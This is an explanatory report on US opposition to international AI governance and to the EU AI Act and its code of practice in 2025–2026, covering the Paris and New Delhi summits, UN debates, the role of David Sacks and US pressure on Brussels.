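# US Opposition to International AI Governance and European AI Rules under David Sacks, 2025–2026

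## David Sacks's post and the rules his government opposed

In 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI issued at an international summit on 11 February. It also rejected any role for the United Nations in governing AI and pressed the European Union to loosen its 2024 AI law, the AI Act. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor informally titled the AI czar, advised President Donald Trump on AI throughout this period. He was one of several officials who argued for the American position, and he did not have the most formal authority among them.

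### An adviser with a 130-day limit

Trump created the position for Sacks and announced it on 5 December 2024, about six weeks before taking office. He said Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration in Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency" (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks had co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, raised money for Trump among technology donors and was close to JD Vance, the incoming vice president. The role was advisory. It did not require Senate confirmation (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*).

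Sacks took the post as a special government employee, a legal status for temporary government workers. Ethics rules are looser for these employees, but in return the statute caps their work at 130 days in any 365, roughly half of an ordinary working year. Any day with pay, or with more than trivial work, counts toward the cap. Sacks remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, and the White House gave him a waiver to keep investments in the industries he advised on. By September 2025 some members of Congress doubted that he was still within the 130-day cap. Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven colleagues wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) that he would have reached his 130th day on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft Ventures had said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, but there was no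 public count of his days.

Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI on his first day in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave Sacks, the president's science adviser and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to identify any agency actions under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy, so that agency heads could suspend, revise or rescind them.

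A second order of the same day, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), made Sacks co-chair of a council that only advises the president. Sacks could therefore draft and recommend, always alongside at least one other official, but could not instruct a department. Neither order gave him a role in foreign negotiations. Any further influence must have come from his standing with Trump and Vance.

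On 26 March 2026 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, as Bose reported for Reuters. He would remain on the science council, where he could make recommendations on technology beyond AI, and he said he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, added that Sacks would co-chair the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The role was not entirely new, because the 2025 order had already attached one of the council's two chairs to Sacks's White House post. Trump had appointed the council's first members only the day before Sacks left, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

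Curi (2026) reported in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* that officials and executives were competing for the job of AI czar in September 2026. Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in early October, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

### Who spoke for the United States abroad

Vance spoke for the United States at the Paris summit, where he told European governments that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake", Fortune reported. A vice president holds elected office and speaks with the president's political backing, but he runs no department and administers no AI policy.

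Kratsios spoke at the United Nations. He directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a post that requires Senate confirmation, and was also the science adviser named alongside Sacks in the two January orders. His formal position was therefore somewhat stronger than Sacks's, though OSTP also coordinates and advises more than it commands.

The State Department is responsible for formal diplomacy and instructs American embassies and missions, including the mission to the EU in Brussels. In spring 2025, that mission wrote to the European Commission opposing the draft code of practice for AI developers. Sacks argued publicly against European rules, and his arguments overlapped with what these officials said. The overlap is evidence of a shared policy, but it does not show that Sacks wrote the speeches or the letter.

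### The summits and the safety institutes

The first of the three things the administration opposed was a series of AI summits. It began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government gathered ministers and company leaders to discuss the safety of the most capable AI models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a nonbinding declaration that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Its practical result was a new type of public body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and develops testing methods but does not license or ban anything. Britain and the United States set up the first two.

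At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. The Biden administration hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Both the American institute and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

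The United States had helped to build much of this. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, traces its role. Under Trump's first administration, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Biden, it joined the Bletchley declaration, led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In 2025, the new administration therefore broke with Trump's own earlier policy as well as Biden's.

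### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The plan for a UN role also predates Trump's return. In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to existing bodies that assess climate change, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Member states took up both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations over the details, which produced the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the United States did not vote against it.

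The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer and none from the UN's own staff. Their main product is an annual report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe the evidence about a risk but may not tell governments what to do about it.

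The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and other groups discuss topics such as safe systems, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. Neither body's mandate covers military AI. The UN secretariat has to support both bodies from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

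Neither body can bind a state. The resolution gives them no power to make rules, inspect laboratories or penalise governments or companies, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. A government worried about where the process might lead could point to the 2027 meeting, whose co-chairs are to hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", as material for a later review of the Global Digital Compact. It could also point out that the advisory body had hoped in 2024 that the dialogue would work towards a multilateral framework. But any such framework would need a further agreement among governments, and the review of the Compact may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

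### The AI Act

The AI Act is a different kind of target because it is binding law, backed by fines. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk and bans those in the top tier, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the bulk scraping of faces from the internet for recognition databases. High-risk uses remain legal on conditions. Before selling software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, a company will have to assess its risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, and provide for human oversight. The third tier, which includes chatbots and image generators, requires disclosure so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a synthetic picture. The remaining uses, such as spam filters and video games, carry no new duties, and the European Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now used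 in Europe in this tier.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* sets out the separate duties the act gives them. Every provider must document its model, pass technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation.

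Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission may lift the presumption for a model that is not among the most advanced, and it may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

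The act covers any company that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The strictest duties fall largely on American companies, since they train most of the biggest models on sale in Europe. Officials in Washington also had a wider worry about the Brussels effect, in which companies often find it convenient to apply EU rules worldwide and other governments then copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012, and EU privacy law is the standard example. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* expresses hope that the law could set a global standard in the same way. Mok doubts this in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, because many countries now want their own AI models and data rules, and some European governments think the act is too heavy. If Mok is right, the influence American officials were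 resisting was already weakening.

The code of practice, unlike the duties, is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. It came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On 1 August the Commission issued a formal opinion that the code meets the act's requirements (CADE Project, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*). A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. But signatories are not legally presumed to comply, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) stressed, so a company that follows the code could in principle still be found in breach.

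A company that does not sign the code must prove compliance by other adequate means. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so it must do this for transparency and copyright.

Although the code is described as "voluntary", Article 56 of the act, in the 2024 wording that DATUREX reproduces, allows the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. The opinion of August 2025 was not an implementing act. Even a successful American campaign against the code would have left the duties for general-purpose models in place, since only an amendment to the AI Act could remove them.

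Those duties were added late. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate chapter for general-purpose models, and negotiators agreed on the current one in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member states, adopts its position |
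| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a provisional agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts it |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office gains power to enforce those duties |
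| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit begin (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin (originally 2 August 2027) |

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the two high-risk dates. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and justified the delay by saying that the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards companies would need. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley (2026) noted, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It did not move the start of the general-purpose duties, although models already on the market in August 2025 have a two-year grace period. The Omnibus also made the act stricter by giving the AI Office more power and by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual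 abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

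## Refusals at the Paris summit and the United Nations

The AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. France wanted the two-day event to bring in investment, and Euronews (2025) described the hosts as "open for business". More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, at least ten times as many as at Bletchley, as Laura Caroli noted in *France’s AI Action Summit* (CSIS).

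Safety had a small place in the official program. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that presentations on security threats and companies' safety plans took place in hotels around the city. Discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by about a hundred experts, happened in a back room.

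### What the signatories agreed to

The Paris statement is short and mostly lists aims. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories pledged to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration and make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". They also wanted AI to be open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and to benefit workers. The practical measures were modest. A group of founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects, and the signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and welcomed an observatory on its energy use. The statement contains no testing requirements, deadlines or limits on AI models.

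Two passages dealt more directly with how to govern AI. In one, the participants reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, which the General Assembly had not yet created. A country that signed was therefore endorsing a UN role. In the other, the participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary safety commitments launched there.

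According to RUSI, the Times reported during the summit that the United States had demanded a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but covers the other two subjects. American pressure may have had little to do with the omission, since a draft published in Transformer's *Leaked* already "barely mentions AI risks".

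### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the second day for about 15 minutes. He said at the start that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States would be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that it would make workers more productive without replacing them.

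His main argument against regulation was economic. He said AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but only if rules did not deter innovators from taking risks. He also questioned the motives of those who asked for rules. He argued that companies that already dominate a market are often the most eager for safety regulation, so governments should ask whether a rule protects the public or the company. That is a reasonable test for any particular rule, but it does not settle whether the risk is real, because a rule can favor a large company and still prevent harm.

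Vance's examples of harmful law were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and its General Data Protection Regulation, which covers privacy. He did not name the AI Act, whose first bans had taken effect nine days earlier. His example of bias was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and he promised that American systems would never restrict citizens' free speech.

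He also warned against buying cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian governments. Partnering with them, he said, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He mentioned surveillance cameras and 5G equipment without naming China. He also promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and misuse.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that possible serious harm can justify rules before it is proven. The institute contrasted that principle with permissionless innovation, under which developers may build and release a technology without prior government approval. Vance was a little more guarded. He wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window".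 He was asking for a different kind of international rule, and had not yet rejected international governance altogether.

Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made some concessions by promising to cut red tape, although Macron added that people would reject AI as unreliable without some regulation. Vance had left by then. Caroli thought Vance and Macron in fact agreed on playing down rights and risks in favor of opportunity and investment.

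### Who signed, and why two governments did not

The Canadian copy of the statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Caroli, writing soon after the summit, counted 61 countries and regional blocs. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and all 27 EU members signed. Six countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

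A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed the declaration because it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. John Tasioulas, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, suspected that Britain wanted to align itself with the United States and already preferred a less precautionary approach than the EU's.

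Washington does not appear to have given a formal reason for declining to sign the Paris statement. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, looked for one in Vance's speech, but Vance never mentioned the statement. Caroli wrote that the Americans had "reportedly chafed" at the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the diversity explanation as speculation. Both accounts fit the administration's politics, but neither is based on a public statement by an official involved in the decision, and neither connects the decision to Sacks.

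The United States and Britain signed none of the three statements issued in Paris, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. One called for companies and countries to share AI's productivity gains fairly and protect workers. Another called for restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, and only 26 countries supported it.

Many people who wanted AI safeguards thought the Paris summit statement contained none, although headlines such as BGR's *US and UK refuse to sign AI safety agreement in Paris* (2025) suggested that the US and UK had rejected a set of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text too vague and unambitious. Its co-founder Max Tegmark called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" in an article carried by Deccan Herald. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's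 AI safety institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by Anthropic, he asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure security risks, with outside evaluators taking part. The Paris statement would have required neither, so the American refusal to sign it did not block any safety rule. "Safety agreement" is a less accurate label for the Paris statement than for what Vance attacked in his speech.

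### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump's January order had called for. The plan has a passage on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and bodies that set technical standards.

America's AI Action Plan supported cooperation among like-minded countries but objected that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas foreign to American values. It also said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommended that the State and Commerce Departments use the American position in international bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence. The United States would stay in these bodies and try to change their direction,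 much as Vance had proposed in Paris.

Sacks signed the plan's introduction with Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The signature links Sacks to the policy on international bodies more firmly than anything from the Paris summit, though it does not show who drafted the passage.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

Kratsios went further in a UN Security Council debate on AI and international peace and security on 24 September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said. South Korea had called the debate, and its president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired it.

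The wording of the rest of the sentence is less certain. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* quotes him as rejecting centralized control "and global governance of AI". The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, has "in global governance", which would leave room for global governance without central control. Kratsios's later remarks in New Delhi make the Axios wording more likely.

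One reason he gave was that a good future with AI depended on free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations, and would not come from bureaucratic management. He also argued that overregulation encourages centralization, which slows innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He said that fixating on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" was a danger to progress.

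Kratsios accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence, destabilize relations between states and strengthen political control. He said national security uses would meet American legal standards for privacy and civil liberties. He offered to help other countries build their own AI systems with American technology, through an export program and "dealmaking and diplomacy". Under this approach, the United States would cooperate with governments as customers and partners, and each country would write its own rules.

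Most of the other leading speakers had spoken before Kratsios and set out a different view. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the new panel and the Global Dialogue would "provide every country a seat at the table". He also called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding ban, by 2026, on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. These proposals went well beyond the two new bodies and give some support to the American suspicion that UN officials wanted more than discussion, though states would still have had to agree to any treaty.

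China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported "the UN in playing a central role in global AI governance". He promised 200 training and assistance programs for developing countries and mentioned China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organization. He criticized "high fences around a small yard", a phrase associated with American controls on technology exports. China could present itself as the defender of the UN while criticizing American restrictions on its access to chips.

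America's allies did not adopt Kratsios's position either. Denmark's representative, who spoke immediately after him, supported a "cohesive global framework for AI governance". Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis of Greece compared governing AI to building institutions for nuclear energy and arms control, and said the UN had a historic responsibility. He also wanted democracies to invest in defensive military AI because hostile states were "racing ahead". Lee argued that countries could compete for national advantage and still agree on common norms.

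The British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, was closer to the American approach in practice. He called for new safeguards and respect for international law but emphasized resilience and Britain's AI Security Institute more than any international regulator.

The deepest disagreement was about where power over AI already lies. Kratsios feared that global rules would concentrate it, while Sierra Leone's foreign minister thought a few countries and companies already held it and wanted a global framework to limit them. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data.

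American exports could ease that shortage, but they would not necessarily give African governments more control. Somalia's president warned of a new technological dependency. Global rules would not supply computing power, which may be why several of these speakers asked for technical help as well as regulation.

Russia's representative objected on different grounds, doubting that AI in general fell within the Security Council's mandate and complaining that Western states held too many of the seats. The United States was therefore not alone in resisting a particular UN forum, though its rejection was much broader.

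### The vote on the scientific panel and the New Delhi summit

The administration did not force a vote when the General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue, but it took a harder line in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. The American delegate argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Since the panel cannot even recommend policy, this was an objection to any UN work on AI governance.

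A week later Kratsios led the American delegation to the next summit in the series, in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue, which had not yet held its first annual meeting, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

Most of Kratsios's reasons were familiar, but he now put more emphasis on the interests of poorer countries. He argued that policy focused on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy. He also approved of the summit's new name, the AI Impact Summit, and called the move away from "safety" "clearly a positive development".

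The United States then endorsed the summit's final declaration, as did China and Britain. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no binding commitments. Endorsing it was consistent with Kratsios's speech because it gave no international body authority over American companies or policy.

The Paris statement was also non-binding, so legal effect cannot explain why Washington refused it but accepted the later text. The new emphasis that Kratsios praised is a more likely explanation. The administration would join other governments in a general statement about AI when it liked the contents, but opposed a continuing role for the UN.

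### American policy after Sacks

The US position hardened in public after Sacks left the White House in March 2026. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth". Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported them.

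A UN committee vote on an AI governance draft in November 2026 is weaker evidence of the same policy, because many of America's usual critics on AI also opposed the draft. Russia had introduced it, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant gives 42. The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies. The EU objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks in that process had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called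 its own objections mainly procedural. These other governments were resisting a Russian text, and their votes do not mean they had come to share Washington's rejection of UN governance. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

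## US pressure on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

When Trump returned to office, the AI Act was already law, but its code of practice for general-purpose models was still a draft. Thirteen independent experts were writing it for the European Commission. In early 2025, most American objections to the act targeted the code, which was easier to change than the law.

### Too strict for companies, too weak for lawmakers

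Technology companies were the first to complain about the code. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called it "unworkable and infeasible" at a Brussels event and said Meta would not sign it as it stood, according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Kaplan also said that the Trump administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure officials understood "what we experience". A Google executive said the guidelines on copyright and outside testing went too far.

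The experts drafting the code made some concessions before the administration wrote to Brussels. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), their third draft, released on 11 March, contained two commitments for all developers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that the draft removed performance indicators, narrowed third-party evaluations and gave companies more flexibility in how they met the safety aims.

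Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act thought the experts drafting the code had conceded too much. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks companies were to treat as systemic, and the first also included large-scale disinformation. Fortune reported that the third draft listed risks to democracy and fundamental rights only "for potential consideration".

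On 25 March, eight of the negotiators, from the center-right to the Greens, protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that the drafters had confused two steps in the law. A model's capabilities or reach determines whether the stricter duties apply. Once they apply, the developer must deal with every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights. The negotiators said a code could not narrow what Parliament and the member states had agreed.

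Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiating team, told Fortune that he thought the United States was applying pressure. He called it "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough".

### The April letter

A month later, the US government made the opposite complaint, that the code demanded more than the law did. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported on 25 April, in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments urging them not to adopt the code in its current form.

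The mission did not publish the letter. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received it. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for its account of the contents, but Politico obtained the letter itself, and the regulatory news service MLex saw a detailed commentary that accompanied the American protest.

One of Bloomberg's sources said the mission had called the code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the whole AI Act. Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, quoted the letter for Politico: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." The mission echoed the Commission's recent emphasis on innovation and said the code had to improve "to better enable AI innovation".

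*How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gives the most detailed list of requests. The administration wanted a more flexible and less prescriptive code that kept closer to the AI Act, protected trade secrets better and clarified its relationship to EU copyright law. Heiber raised similar concerns in comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, objecting that the draft could force companies to reveal trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones, and would subject companies to testing by "undefined third parties".

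The mission's largest request was for the EU to pause the act's entire phased introduction unless it addressed the American concerns, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). Bertuzzi described the request as a choice between pausing the act and at least fixing the code, which is less absolute than the headlines about ditching the rulebook. The mission also offered the help of American technical experts, which suggests it expected to negotiate over the text.

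These reports attribute the letter to the mission and the administration, and none of them mentions Sacks.

The Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the code a few days after the letter, but the letter was only one possible reason. An official in the Commission's AI Office told Euronews that participants had asked for more time to comment (Kroet, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had not noticed American companies becoming less cooperative since Trump took office. *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of finding copyright terms acceptable to both AI developers and the creative industries.

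Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunities. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, pointed out that model developers made up only 5% of the participating organizations, though this figure does not measure their influence.

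### The final code and its signatories

The final code of July 2025 met some American requests better than others. Google had criticized the requirement for independent outside evaluation, and there had been talk of dropping it. The third draft narrowed the requirement, but Technology's Legal Edge noted that the final version made such evaluation mandatory.

The safety chapter shrank from 16 commitments to 10, and Inside Global Tech's *AI Office publishes final version of the Code of Practice* (2025) described it as much shorter and simpler than the previous draft. One dropped commitment would have required larger companies to share their best methods for evaluating models. Another would have required developers to work towards a demanding level of protection against theft, as defined by the research institute RAND. Developers must still decide before release how much risk is acceptable,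 reduce the risks they find and keep monitoring the model.

Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* concluded that the copyright measures were similar in substance to those in the third draft, but that the final text "significantly raises the bar for compliance". The Americans had asked for clarity on copyright, which is compatible with stricter requirements.

The shorter safety chapter is the best evidence that the letter had some effect. But the experts had begun loosening the text in March, before the letter, and companies were asking for the same thing, so the letter may have reinforced a change that was already under way.

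Most of the large American developers signed the code of practice. Euronews counted 26 signatories on 1 August, while the European Commission's later list has 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

| Position on the code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and 13 others |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
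| Refused | Meta |

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", much the same objection the mission had raised. xAI accepted the safety part but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google agreed to sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version, but it still worried about copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

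Kratsios said on 30 July that it was "unfortunate" that American companies had to sign the code to reach the European market (Bertuzzi 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). This was an exaggeration, since Meta refused to sign, though the legal duties behind the code still applied to it.

OpenAI soon recommended that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*. If California had agreed, developers could have complied with state rules by signing a code that the US government opposed.

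### Trade threats and the renamed safety institute

While the experts were finishing the code, the administration gave a technical agency, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, the job of resisting foreign regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, listed among the institute's new tasks to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute would also continue to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers, while the EU was asking the same companies for similar tests as a legal duty.

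Trade offered stronger leverage, but most American trade complaints concerned European laws other than the AI Act. In April 2025, for example, the EU fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under its competition rules, and a spokesman for the White House National Security Council called this "economic extortion". Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, also wrote to EU leaders about Americans' freedom of speech. At Davos in January 2025, Trump had described EU technology rules as "a form of taxation", which was broad enough to cover almost any of them.

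In *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected the differences over AI regulation to come up in trade talks, with higher tariffs on European goods as a possible threat. Yet the trade deal announced on 27 July contained no terms on AI or digital rules, according to RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025). Chatham House noted in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) that Lutnick had not ruled out further talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies".

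In a joint statement on 21 August, the US and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without mentioning the AI Act. Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or laws on digital services and markets. Although these threats concerned other laws, they could have made European officials more cautious about regulating AI, since the Commission was defending all of its technology laws against the same government.

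Before the Davos meeting in January 2026, Kratsios told NBC News that he would urge other technology ministers to avoid "overburdening regulations, like the EU AI Act, which are an absolute disaster", according to Perlo's *White House tech chief slams EU AI Act, champions Trump’s approach*. He was still pressing the point after Sacks left. At a G20 innovation summit in September 2026, Kratsios asked what governments should and should not do, and Elon Musk answered that new things were "generally default illegal" in the EU.

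Virkkunen replied that the difference was not "so like black and white", according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). She said similar safeguards in the United States often came through court cases. By then the Trump administration had its own voluntary process for reviewing some advanced models before release, which could give officials access for up to 30 days.

### Why the EU amended the AI Act

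The EU had begun to soften its AI policy before the April letter. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made technology companies pay for harm their AI systems caused. Nover reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* that Virkkunen said the Commission was softening its rules to encourage innovation and investment, not because of American pressure. Her denial is weak evidence on its own, since few officials would admit to giving way to a foreign government. But the European pressure she described was real, and some of it began before Trump's second term.

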